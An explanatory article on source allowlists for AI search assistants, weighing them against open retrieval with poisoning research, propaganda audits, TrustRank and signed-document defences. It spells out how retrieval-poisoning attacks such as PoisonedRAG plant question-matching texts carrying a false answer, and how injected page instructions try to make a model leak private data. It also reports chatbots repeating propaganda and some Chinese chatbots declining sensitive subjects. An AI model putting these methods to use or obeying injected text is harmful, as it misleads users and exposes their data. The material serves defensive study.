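# Source whitelists in AI assistants: manipulation resistance and its costs

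## How a source whitelist works in an AI assistant

A source whitelist, which software developers more often call an allowlist, is a list of the only websites or publishers that an AI assistant may use when it looks something up. It is one proposed defence against manipulation for retrieval-augmented assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI Mode, which fetch documents for a question and write their answers from them. Fetching lets an assistant report events that came after its training, but it also means that anyone who can publish a page the assistant will fetch can try to change what it tells its users. A whitelist excludes most of these outsiders, along with most of the web, and gives whoever keeps the list influence over what many people read. The alternative is open retrieval, in which the assistant searches the whole indexed web and excludes no source in advance because of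 its publisher.

### From question to answer

A source whitelist governs only what an assistant fetches, so it does not affect answers the assistant gives without searching. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, the model searches when a request depends on current or changing information, such as prices or recent news, and answers questions about established facts, mathematics or coding concepts from its training.

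When AI assistants do search, they follow much the same steps. In *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) treat the whole assistant as a function that takes a user's question and some personal information about the user, and returns an answer. A code sample in OpenAI's *Web search*, another guide for developers, provides a question to follow through the steps: how do doctors use semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, to treat diabetes?

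A language model begins by rewriting the question as several search queries. The semaglutide question might become "semaglutide type 2 diabetes dosing", "semaglutide trial blood sugar" and "semaglutide approved uses". Google calls this query fan-out. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may send narrower queries after reviewing the first results, and it may use saved facts about the user when wording them. The user therefore does not choose the searches that determine which pages the assistant can consider.

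A search engine then looks up each query in its index, the store of pages its crawler has already collected, and ranks the matches. The assistant takes only the few highest-ranked pages (called the "top k" in technical writing). There may be a thousand reliable pages about semaglutide, but those ranked lower have no effect on the answer.

Text from the remaining pages goes into the model's context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. Space there is limited and costs money, so most systems cut the material down first. In the scheme Mochizuki and colleagues describe, the assistant summarises each page. Anthropic offers a basic search tool that loads every result into the window. In newer versions, Claude first writes and runs a small program that discards irrelevant results but does not check who published them.

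Last, the model writes its answer and attaches citations. In the formal scheme, each sentence has a set of citations, which can be empty. A sentence on approved uses of semaglutide might cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a sentence on trial results might cite a journal abstract, and a linking sentence might cite nothing. OpenAI lets developers see every web address the model consulted, and that list is often longer than the list of citations, so a reader who follows every link may still miss a page that shaped the answer.

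### Where a source rule can act

Someone who wants to control the sources behind the semaglutide answer can step in at several points along this route.

The earliest point at which a whitelist can apply is the index, since no query can retrieve a page that the engine never stored. Google's *Web Grounding for Enterprise* describes a service that answers from a reduced web index, which Google selects automatically to suit customers in healthcare, finance and the public sector. Google recommends ordinary search to customers who do not need the extra compliance controls, saying that its index is broader and more up to date. Publishers also affect what is indexed. To be eligible for ChatGPT's search results, a site has to admit OpenAI's crawler, so a whitelist entry may have little effect if the publisher has blocked it.

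Whitelists and blocklists usually act at the next point, the search itself. A whitelist returns results only from the listed domains, while a blocklist excludes the listed sources and allows everything else. OpenAI's sample request for the semaglutide question uses both. It allows five domains: PubMed (a US government index of medical papers), the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the FDA. It also blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia, which looks redundant because the search is already confined to the five allowed domains. A whitelist excludes a new health site that nobody has assessed, whether it is good or bad, but a blocklist allows it until someone notices it and adds it to the list.

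A softer rule applies during re-ranking, after the search engine has found matches and before the assistant takes the top few. A source can have a reliability weight, a number that raises or lowers its rank without excluding it. A forum thread about semaglutide would rank below the FDA's page, but it could still reach the top few if the search found nothing better.

Source ratings can be applied as late as after the model has written its answer, as labels beside the citations. The rating firm NewsGuard announced in May 2026 that its reliability ratings now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). A label can warn readers about a bad page, but it doesn't change which pages the model retrieves or what it has already written from them, and it helps only readers who look at it.

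All of this assumes that the assistant searches the live web, but many do not. A hospital, for example, could load its own treatment guidelines into a private collection and have the assistant answer from those alone. Google's *Grounding API* and OpenAI's *Deep research* both provide for private collections. Mochizuki and colleagues distinguish sharply between a private collection, which is fixed, curated and closed, and the web, which is open to anyone and constantly changing. The distinction matters for reading the research because many experiments that tried to mislead assistants used closed collections, which an attacker would first have to break into.

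A whitelist of web domains falls somewhere between the two. Whoever approves the FDA's domain is approving a publisher rather than individual pages, so whatever the FDA posts next week will be allowed without further vetting. Some tools can also search saved web content without going online, as in the "cached" mode described in the guide to OpenAI's Agents API, also titled *Web search*. This guards against changes made after a page was saved, but not against misleading pages already in the saved copy.

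### The controls that products offer

Ordinary users meet these rules most directly in ChatGPT's deep research mode, which plans a longer investigation, reads many sources and produces a report with citations. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a menu where the user enters websites or domains before the work starts. Below the list is a switch labeled "Prioritize these sites, but allow full-web search". With the switch off, the research stays within the named sites. Turning it on changes the whitelist into a set of reliability weights, so ChatGPT gives those sites more weight but also searches the rest of the web. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* reported the choice of sites as a new feature of that upgrade. By default, deep research still uses the public web and any files the user uploads.

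Companies that build their own assistants on these models have finer controls. In OpenAI's search tool, a developer can list up to 100 allowed domains or up to 100 blocked ones, and each entry includes the site's subdomains. Anthropic's *Server tools* describes similar rules. A request can include an allowed list or a blocked list, but not both. An entry for example.com also covers docs.example.com, but an entry for docs.example.com covers only that subdomain. Entries can also name part of a site, such as example.com/blog. Google's search grounding uses a list of excluded domains, limited to 2,000 by default.

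A source list can fail to block pages that a developer expects it to block. Anthropic's web fetch tool, a companion to its search tool, opens a particular address and matches on the domain alone, so an entry that includes a path never matches. A developer who blocks example.com/blog therefore keeps the blog out of search results but doesn't stop web fetch from opening it. Filters may also miss domains that are listed correctly. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, one developer reported that blocked domains still appeared among the consulted sources in 13 of 213 tests, about 6 per cent. This is one person's experience with a blocklist on a small model, and it doesn't show that allowed lists have the same problem, but it is a reason to check the list of consulted sources before trusting the setting.

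A deeper limitation is that all of these tools identify a source by its web address. People who argue about trustworthy sources usually mean publishers or authors, and a domain only roughly identifies either. PubMed's domain carries abstracts from thousands of journals of very uneven quality. A newspaper's domain may carry reporting, opinion, paid advertorials and readers' comments. Whitelisting a domain allows everything on it, unless the tool accepts URL paths and the site keeps its sections under separate paths.

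### Who draws up the list

The same mechanism can serve very different interests, depending on who fills it in.

When a user names sites for a deep research task, the choice affects only that user. Google has also been moving toward user-chosen sources. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Citations With Source Preferences For Preferred Sources*, reported that Google was testing a button beside AI Mode's citations that opens the user's own list of preferred sources for editing.

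The company that deploys an assistant can also set the whitelist. A health insurer that builds a chatbot for its members, for example, would set the allowed domains in its software, and members might never learn that a list exists. Organisations can also impose lists on their own staff and developers. Under the 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a single request could narrow the organisation's list but not override or extend it. OpenAI's *Deep research* (2025) similarly lets workspace administrators control who can use the feature.

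AI developers choose sources even when they don't publish a list. Google picks the contents of its enterprise index. OpenAI ranks ChatGPT's search results by "multiple factors" meant to surface relevant and reliable information, and does not guarantee any site a place. Because a developer's decision affects every user of the product at once, the debate over whitelists is mostly about developers.

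Two parties outside the product could also decide which sources are allowed. A rating firm can sell its scores to a developer or deploying company, which could then admit every site that scores above a threshold and leave the judgement of individual sites to the firm. A government could pass a law requiring assistants to use certain sources or forbidding others. None of the product controls described above uses a list from a government.

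These lists are nested. A user can choose only from sites the employer permits, and the employer can permit only sites the developer has indexed. The user can therefore narrow the selection but can't add back a source that the employer or developer has left out.

### Ways of gaming an assistant

Whether any of these rules works depends on how someone is trying to manipulate the assistant, because a source rule protects against some methods better than others.

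Retrieval poisoning means changing an assistant's answers by placing text where the assistant will fetch it. Zou and colleagues formalised it in an attack called PoisonedRAG. According to Mochizuki and colleagues, the planted text must rank high enough for the assistant to retrieve it, and the model must then use it in the answer. A small amount of text can be enough. The attack works better on questions with one short answer, such as who runs a particular company, than on open-ended ones. A whitelist addresses the first requirement by excluding text on unlisted sites from the ranking. It does little about the second, because once a page is in the context window, the model may use it regardless of the list.

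Optimising pages for AI answers is a commercial practice related to poisoning. Practitioners of generative engine optimisation (GEO), also called answer engine optimisation (AEO), adjust a page's structure and wording to make assistants more likely to cite it. Much of this is legitimate, as when a clinic wants assistants to quote its opening hours correctly, but the same techniques also help people spread false claims. Google tells site owners that many of the advertised "hacks" do not work on its search. It also now counts attempts to manipulate its AI-generated answers as spam. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates this clarification to 15 May 2026 and describes it as an application of existing rules.

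A state or a political campaign can flood the web with propaganda by publishing the same claims across many pages and sites, so that some of them turn up whichever queries the assistant sends. Repetition can also affect which answer the assistant gives once it has retrieved the pages. Mochizuki and colleagues cite experiments in which assistants given conflicting documents tended to favour the answer that more documents supported, though the minority claim could still appear. The danger is greatest where few reliable pages exist to outnumber the planted ones.

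Attackers who use prompt injection instead want the model to do something its operator never intended, such as sending private data to an outsider. OpenAI defines prompt injection as smuggling additional instructions into the model's input, for example in the body of a web page. The page's visible content may be accurate. OpenAI warns that no automated filter catches every case. Its precautions include running the public web research first and giving the model access to private records only in a separate step without web access.

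What these methods share is the need to get text onto a page that the assistant will read, and that is much harder on some sites than on others. Mochizuki and colleagues call the difficulty of publishing under a given source's name its content-injection barrier. They sort publishers into three levels:

- Low: sites where users or owners can freely publish or edit, such as Reddit, X and personal blogs.
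- Medium: news media and other companies or organisations with an editorial process, where bias or commercial interest may still appear.
- High: academic and government sites, which are hard to manipulate and whose authors are supposed to stay neutral.

Their study concerned political questions, so they put the official sites of the party in question and those of its rivals into separate classes. To sort the rest, they gave two AI models each page's address and its domain's registration record, and settled disagreements between the models by hand.

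The barrier measures how hard it is to publish on a source, not how accurate the source is. A semaglutide manufacturer's website would sit at the medium level although the company profits from the drug, and a careful endocrinologist's blog would sit at the low level. Difficulty of entry is still the right way to judge a whitelist's resistance to planted text, and the source that is easiest to publish on matters most. Most of the five health domains in OpenAI's example belong at the high level, but if Reddit were added as a sixth, anyone with an account could again put text where the assistant will look.

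## The case for answering only from vetted sources

Supporters of restricting assistants to vetted sources argue that it is easy to plant content on most of the web. Anyone can publish a page, and one person using an AI model can publish thousands. An assistant reads only a few pages for each question, so an attacker who gets a handful of texts into the search results may control the answer. If the assistant judges pages by their content, the attacker can revise a page until it passes. There are fewer publishers than pages, and publishers change more slowly. A person can investigate a publisher once and apply the verdict to all its pages.

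In *RAGShield*, a design for protecting government document collections, Patil (2026) describes content analysis as an arms race, because filters have more trouble spotting planted text as it becomes more fluent. The fluency of a document doesn't affect whether a signature proving its origin is valid. In *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026) discuss the Doppelganger operation, in which more than 700 websites spread Russian propaganda behind the copied designs of real news outlets. Because a system that scores pages on layout and wording could rate such copies highly, Mochizuki and Noguchi conclude that the system must also consider who the publisher is.

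### How few planted texts it takes

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) made the best-known measurement of the danger. They used the 2,681,468-text collection for Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries paired with Wikipedia passages. For each target question, they picked a false answer and added five texts of their own to the collection. The system then gave the false answer to 97 per cent of those questions. Their attacker could not read the collection, could not query the language model and knew nothing about the retriever, the component that selects texts.

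Each planted text joins two passages. Suppose the attacker wants the system to name Tim Cook as the chief executive of OpenAI. One passage closely resembles the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", so that the retriever ranks the text among its top matches. The other states the false answer so plainly that a model given only this text would repeat it. The attacker needs both, since a text identical to the question would rank very high but contain no answer. Zou and colleagues tried several defences, including paraphrasing and a screen for statistically odd wording, and found them insufficient. They also cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents.

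Those experiments used GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and other models that are now old, and few correct texts competed with the planted ones. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved texts include more planted ones than correct ones. The paper introduces another attack, CorruptRAG, which is designed so that each planted text can work by itself.

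Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested how competition from correct texts affects poisoning attacks. They ran 13 attacks and seven defences on five standard sets of questions, then added texts containing the correct answers to each collection. The table gives the share of attacked questions on which the system returned the attacker's answer, for PoisonedRAG and for the version of CorruptRAG that remained more effective. MS MARCO is a set of questions drawn from Bing searches.

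| Attack and question set | Standard collection | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, Natural Questions | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| PoisonedRAG, MS MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG, MS MARCO | 96% | 66% | 44% |

The 97 per cent figure is therefore close to a worst case. On a topic with plenty of accurate text, a few planted texts have little effect. The risk is greater for narrow questions, such as those about a small company or a local candidate, where reliable pages are scarce. Researchers call such a gap a data void. But CorruptRAG retained much of its effectiveness even against the largest collections, so having plenty of accurate text is only partial protection.

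Filters that examine content have also improved. *ShieldRAG* (2026) reports that poisoning still badly affects an undefended system, but its filter held the PoisonedRAG attack to a 2 per cent success rate on Natural Questions, in a test with a small Llama model and five planted texts per question. With the filter, the system answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly. When the attacker combined several methods, the success rate rose to 5 per cent and accuracy fell to 77 per cent.

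### What assistants cite on the open web

In experiments like these, researchers put the poisoned text into the collection themselves. On the live web, an attacker first has to get a page retrieved, and how hard that is depends on which publishers an assistant tends to use. Mochizuki and colleagues measured this for politics. They wrote 20 questions about party positions, such as whether a party prioritizes restraining government debt over investing in growth, and asked them about nine Japanese and five American parties, for a total of 280 questions. In September 2025, they put each question five times to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search on, and collected 4,200 answers.

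The headline figure is that about 30 per cent of citations go to low-barrier sources, which require no more than registration to publish on. The breakdown is less alarming, because only Gemini reached that level, with 30.9 per cent on American questions. On Japanese questions, the share was 19.9 per cent for Gemini and 7.2 per cent for OpenAI's model.

An assistant's exposure to manipulation depended heavily on how often it cited the party's own website, which outsiders cannot easily write on. In Japan, party websites made up about 60 per cent of citations for all three assistants. In the United States, the share was 43.9 per cent for OpenAI and under 30 per cent for Claude and Gemini, which left more room for other sources. For the small Libertarian and Constitution parties, Claude and Gemini drew around 40 per cent of their citations from low-barrier sources, as one would expect where few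 other sources exist.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of a page's influence on an answer. Mochizuki and colleagues compared the answers with the cited pages sentence by sentence and found that low-barrier pages tended to match the answers less closely than official and academic pages.

Mochizuki and Noguchi repeated the exercise in May 2026 with new questions and 3,861 answers. Low-barrier sources now made up at most 0.1 per cent of GPT-5's citations in the United States and Japan. A newer version of Gemini still drew on them for 12.9 per cent of its citations in the United States and 17.2 per cent in Japan. Because the questions had changed, the two sets of figures do not show a clean trend, but the gap between products in the second set is large. Telling the assistant about the user's political views and knowledge barely changed which kinds of publisher it cited.

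GPT-5's citations also differed a good deal from the top ten results of an ordinary search engine, with far more pages from the parties themselves. A developer can evidently keep easily written pages out of political answers almost completely. Mochizuki and Noguchi saw only the citations, so a hidden list, a ranking rule or the model's tendencies could each explain the pattern. They also warn against treating the parties' sites as the ideal source, since a party may present itself too favourably. The researchers in both studies measured how exposed the assistants were, but planted nothing to test whether anyone could exploit that exposure.

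### Sites that pose as news outlets

Evidence of real manipulation attempts comes mostly from the rating firm NewsGuard. In its first chatbot audit, in July 2024, ten leading models repeated false claims from Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, 31.75 per cent of the time, according to the law and national security site Lawfare. The chatbots failed to recognise that the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post" were Russian fronts posing as local newspapers.

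In March 2025 NewsGuard reported a similar rate, about a third, for false claims spread by the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. NewsGuard also says that one Russian operation, which it does not name, published 6.3 million articles in 2025 to spread 207 false claims.

Web search did not obviously help. The Decoder reported that the chatbots declined to answer 31 per cent of NewsGuard's questions in August 2024, but none a year later, when they could search the live web. Instead of declining, some drew on the polluted pages. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that they also sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian lookalikes.

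NewsGuard's percentages come from asking chatbots about false claims it has already debunked, so a rate of one in three does not mean that a third of all answers about the news are false. Other tests have had mixed results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots handled it well, while Forum AI, in a study of four chatbots and more than 3,100 questions, found at least one factual error in nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) led with a 90 per cent failure rate on election questions from the Forum AI study, but that figure also counts bias and poor choice of sources.

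American political groups run websites that look like local newspapers. For its September 2026 audit, NewsGuard asked seven chatbots about the coming midterm elections to see whether they would use these sites. Novaknown reports that 81 of the 168 answers (48.2 per cent) cited at least one such site, and only one of those 81 identified a cited site as partisan. According to the Politico Magazine article that presented the findings, quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), voters were receiving "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries".

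A month later, the American broadcaster NPR found much the same thing in its own investigation. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, described sites of unknown origin aimed at competitive races for the House of Representatives. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network of sites in 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected. The security firm VisionHeight had identified a group of 37 sites, ten of which each promoted a single Democrat.

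The Kalamazoo Beacon, one of the ten, shows why advocates would rather judge publishers than pages. When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Beacon. A single Beacon article about McCann's plans might look like ordinary campaign coverage, and everything in it could be true. But the site had published 16 stories, all of them about McCann. A person deciding whether to approve the site would notice this within minutes, whereas an assistant that fetches one article at a time has no particular reason to check the others.

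The same investigation also contains evidence against the need for a whitelist. Huo found that Google's products, which search the open web, avoided promoting these sites.

### Spreading trust from a vetted core

Search engines faced a version of this problem two decades ago. Spammers filled pages with invisible keywords. They also set up thousands of bogus pages all linking to one target, because the engines ranked pages partly by their incoming links. Search companies employed people to find the offenders, which was slow and expensive. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed having experts vet a small number of sites and using a program to extend their judgement to the rest.

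Their method rests on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Experts approve some seed pages. Each seed passes trust to the pages it links to, and those pages pass on a smaller amount in turn. Bad pages often link to good ones, but they gain nothing by it, because trust flows only in the direction of the link. The scores satisfy this equation:

t = αTt + (1 − α)d

Here t lists each page's trust score. T is a matrix that records the links. If a page links to five others, each of them receives a fifth of that page's score. The list d records the experts' verdicts, with a total of 1 split equally among the approved pages and 0 for every other page. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much trust comes through links and how much comes directly from the experts. Each link multiplies the trust passed through it by α, so trust fades with distance from the approved pages.

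Take a web of four pages. Page 1 links to page 2, page 2 links to page 3, and page 3 links to pages 2 and 4. The experts have approved only page 2, and α is 0.85. Page 1 scores 0, since nothing links to it and no expert has approved it. The other scores depend on one another:

- t₂ = 0.85 × (t₁ + t₃/2) + 0.15
- t₃ = 0.85 × t₂
- t₄ = 0.85 × t₃/2

Solving these gives 0.235 for page 2, 0.200 for page 3 and 0.085 for page 4. If page 1 belongs to a spammer, its link to the approved page has not raised its own score above 0, and the spammer could add a thousand more pages like it without changing any score. PageRank, the older method that TrustRank builds on, starts every page with an equal share, so page 1 would score 0.0375. A spammer could then raise a target page's score by pointing many such pages at it. But TrustRank would also give page 1 a score of 0 if it were an honest new site that nobody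 had linked to yet.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on 31 million sites from the index of the search engine AltaVista and examined more than 2,000 sites by hand. They report that fewer than 200 approved seeds were enough to effectively filter spam out of a significant fraction of the web. They also say spammers can get around the method by posting links on a respectable but unmoderated message board, or by setting up a "honey pot", a set of useful pages that attracts links from good sites and contains hidden links to spam.

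TrustRank supports the claim that a small amount of vetting can have a large effect. It is a weaker precedent for a strict whitelist, because it gives every page a reliability weight. These scores were meant to help search engines adjust rankings or choose which pages an expert should inspect next. Advocates of open retrieval with weighted sources could cite it just as well.

### A news chatbot with a whitelist

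NewsGuard AI, a chatbot launched on 23 June 2026, follows the strict version of the argument by answering questions about the news only from sources NewsGuard has approved (NewsGuard, 2026). NewsGuard's journalists have rated more than 36,000 sources since 2018 against nine criteria of credibility and transparency, and about 12,000 qualify. NewsGuard excludes sources that promote provably false claims, sources operated by a hostile foreign adversary, and sources that score below 60 out of 100 on the criteria. The approved sources include newspapers and broadcasters, opinion sites of the left and right, one-person newsletters, and the websites of local governments, hospitals and research universities.

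The chatbot supplements its list of vetted sources with a check on content. While preparing an answer, it consults NewsGuard's catalogue of some 64,000 claims that its staff have debunked, so that it can cite the debunking if a user asks about one of them.

NewsGuard also makes a financial case, arguing that open retrieval draws on a worsening supply of sources because good publishers increasingly refuse to let AI companies use their work without payment, while propagandists give theirs away. The fact-checking site Snopes, for example, restricts most AI chatbots but has joined NewsGuard's scheme. NewsGuard AI splits its revenue equally with the publishers it cites, according to how often it cites them, and hopes to earn that revenue from $6 monthly subscriptions. In Stelter's CNN report on the launch, *This chatbot wants to solve AI's news problem*, Steven Brill, one of NewsGuard's two chief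 executives, says that only two outlets wanted to opt out and that the service uses only publicly available material, not articles behind paywalls.

In its launch announcement, NewsGuard supported its accuracy claims with its own audits, in which eleven leading models spread false claims on controversial topics 35 per cent of the time, and with a comparison of several chatbots' answers to one query. The audits measure how often competing models make errors. Testing whether the whitelist helps would require asking NewsGuard AI a large number of the same questions and having an independent party grade the answers.

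Independent grading matters because NewsGuard, whose ratings have also drawn political criticism, has a commercial interest in the result. It sells reliability ratings and now a chatbot that competes with the ones it audits. Gordon Crovitz, one of its chief executives, told Stelter that the leading models' weakness against foreign propaganda was one reason the company saw a market opening. NPR's similar finding about fake local news makes the September audit more credible but doesn't confirm its 35 per cent figure.

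### Closed collections and signed documents

Stelter compares NewsGuard AI to specialised tools that have become more widely used in health care and law. Vetting is easier in those fields than in news because the professions have already done much of it. Lawyers broadly agree on which statutes and court decisions are authoritative, and doctors have journals and treatment guidelines. An assistant for either profession can therefore work from a private collection of sources.

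An attacker may still try to slip a document into the collection. Patil likens this to attacks on the software supply chain, in which an intruder inserts malicious code into a product that customers trust. RAGShield therefore requires an attestation for every document, a record with the source's name, the date, a digital fingerprint of the text and a cryptographic signature. It rejects unsigned and forged documents before they reach the index.

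RAGShield then multiplies each accepted document's relevance to the question by a trust value, which is 1.0 for the Federal Register, 0.8 for an agency's own publications and 0.3 for public comments. A public comment with a relevance of 0.9 would score 0.27 and rank below a tax agency's page with a relevance of 0.5, which would score 0.40.

Patil tested the design on 500 passages with 63 attack documents and 200 questions. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded on 8 to 13 per cent of questions, depending on the attacker. Checking documents on entry cut this to zero for outsiders, forgers and attackers who hid text inside a file. It made no difference against insiders with a valid signing key, who succeeded 8 per cent of the time, or 11 per cent when they tailored their documents to the defence. The full system also checks for contradictions between new documents and established ones,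 which cut both figures to zero. But when an insider changed single numbers in 20 documents already in the collection, the attack succeeded on 17.5 per cent of questions.

These results come from a very small collection with simulated signatures. Most government documents carry no signature yet, although the US Government Publishing Office does sign the Federal Register. Patil argues that partial signing would still help in proportion, so that signing 90 per cent of a collection would cut outsiders' success to at most a tenth. PoisonedRAG gives reason to doubt this, because five texts among 2.68 million were enough there. If outsiders can add any unsigned documents, even a large signed share may offer very little protection.

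*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar defence for an assistant that answers questions about building rules. The most effective layer admitted only documents whose fingerprints were on an approved list, regardless of their content. It kept out every planted passage. Some attacks still succeeded because LightRAG, the underlying software, also gives the model short descriptions of things and relationships extracted from the documents, and the filter did not cover those descriptions.

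The approved list also could not distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine amendment that nobody had registered yet, a weakness that matters more in a field where the rules keep changing. When the researchers tested an unregistered amendment, blocking it did no harm, but only because its wording leaked through the unguarded descriptions in 14 of 16 measurable cases. A filter that worked as intended would have left users with the old rule.

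## The case for searching openly and weighing sources

Supporters of open retrieval think the problem of the unregistered amendment affects every list of approved sources. A list shuts out true pages along with false ones, and someone has to notice and fix each omission. Supporters would let the assistant search the whole web, work out who published each page, and give more weight to the more reliable ones. The assistant could then still use an unvetted page when no other page has the facts.

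The case for searching openly depends on how well AI models judge sources, and on whether a wide search helps them do it. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR about conspiracy theories that had been debunked only in Turkish. A chatbot found the Turkish material and explained it to him. Someone drawing up a whitelist for English speakers would probably not have thought to include it.

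### Testing chatbots on state propaganda

NPR ran the most direct test of that judgement with NewsGuard in July 2026. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025, with a fact-check of each. For each narrative, the researchers wrote one neutral question, such as whether an event had happened, and one leading question that assumed the falsehood, such as why it had happened. NewsGuard typed the 30 questions into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR collected the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and the AI summaries that the first three sometimes place above their links.

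One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery. Russia had shelled the monastery, a UNESCO World Heritage Site, in June, and Kremlin-aligned accounts had blamed Ukraine. All six chatbots and Google's summary rejected the premise.

NPR graded each answer on whether it opened with an accurate yes or no, or with a direct challenge to the false premise; whether it accurately analysed the premise or its sourcing at any point; and whether it reached the correct conclusion. An answer that met all three criteria counted as a debunk. An answer that met none was a complete failure, and one that met only some was "muddled", which NPR also counted as a failure. By this fairly strict standard, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time.

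NPR compared chatbots with search engines only on outright failures, in which nothing challenged the falsehood. A results page failed only if every relevant link repeated the false claim uncritically, so a page with several bad links and one good one passed. The chatbots still failed less often. A hurried reader might well click one of the bad links, so the comparison probably makes the search engines look better than they are.

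The AI summaries did worse than the plain links. Together they debunked most of the narratives, but they failed outright more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the false narratives, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result rests on fewer than 15 answers. Open retrieval evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement, since products searching much the same web got very different results.

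Google disputed the method. Its spokesperson, Davis Thompson, said the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use, and that many of the supposed failures gave people useful context and links. The first objection applies equally to NewsGuard's own audits, and it does little to ease concerns about manipulation, because propagandists do well on questions that few people ask. The second has some force for muddled answers, though one from Meta AI suggests its limits. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the magazine Le Point. The magazine had never published such a report, but a video impersonating it had made the claim. Meta AI didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

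Thirty questions is also a small sample. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro criticise earlier tests of this kind for using few questions, not making clear how they were constructed, and overlooking the uncertainty in the models' answers.

The result looks good partly because of what NPR compared it with. NewsGuard (2026) found that leading chatbots repeat false claims on controversial news topics 28.79 per cent of the time, and called the results "alarming". NPR found a similar failure rate, about a quarter, but wrote in its headline that the chatbots "did surprisingly well". The argument about whitelists still needs a comparison with an assistant that answers the same 30 questions from approved sources only.

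Part of the apparent harm from web access in NewsGuard's earlier audits comes from chatbots attempting questions they used to refuse. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the share of responses that spread false claims rose from 18 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent a year later. But in 2024 the chatbots answered only 69 per cent of the questions, so about 26 per cent of the answers they gave were false.

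### When bad sources get through

In the NPR test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a narrative than in those where it succeeded, which favours the whitelist. A study in Germany, summarised in EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub*, put 675 queries to five AI systems and found that Claude cited sites from the Pravda network several times. The state-aligned pages in the NPR test may have misled the model, in which case excluding them would have helped. But some narratives may have had little reliable coverage, which would produce both more state-aligned citations and more failures. NPR's comparison can't separate the two explanations.

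A model's judgement also varies with the language of the question. In the NPR test, which was in English, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers for a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked a similar question in Mandarin for its own audit, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the claim that more than a third of Taiwan's people had signed. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, one of 13 fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government. Overall, chatbots spread pro-China falsehoods 33 per cent of the time in Mandarin and 24 per cent in English.

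A developer that leaves the weighing of sources to its model still influences the result through training. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for ten Western ones. This was mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

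### Data voids

One explanation for why chatbots repeat propaganda is "grooming," in which propagandists flood the web with false claims so that AI models absorb them in training or find them when they search. Another is the data void, a topic with so little reliable coverage that the assistant uses whatever it can find.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a 2025 study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, tested whether chatbots link to Pravda sites because the network has flooded the web or because of data voids. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city, which gave 416 answers. Three prompts concerned broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked. Five came from NewsGuard's report on the Pravda network, and five mirrored specific claims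 in Pravda stories that were too obscure for anyone to have debunked. Links to Pravda sites should have appeared across all the types of prompt if flooding the web had worked, but clustered around the obscure ones if data voids were to blame.

Only 34 of the 416 answers, or 8 per cent, cited a Pravda site. Of these, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's prompts, and the other 20 were responses to prompts about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia that closely matched Pravda's own stories. Of all the answers, 21, or 5 per cent, endorsed a false claim. NewsGuard had reported 33 per cent for the same network a month earlier. The researchers say that NewsGuard relied on obscure prompts, did not publish the full set, and mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

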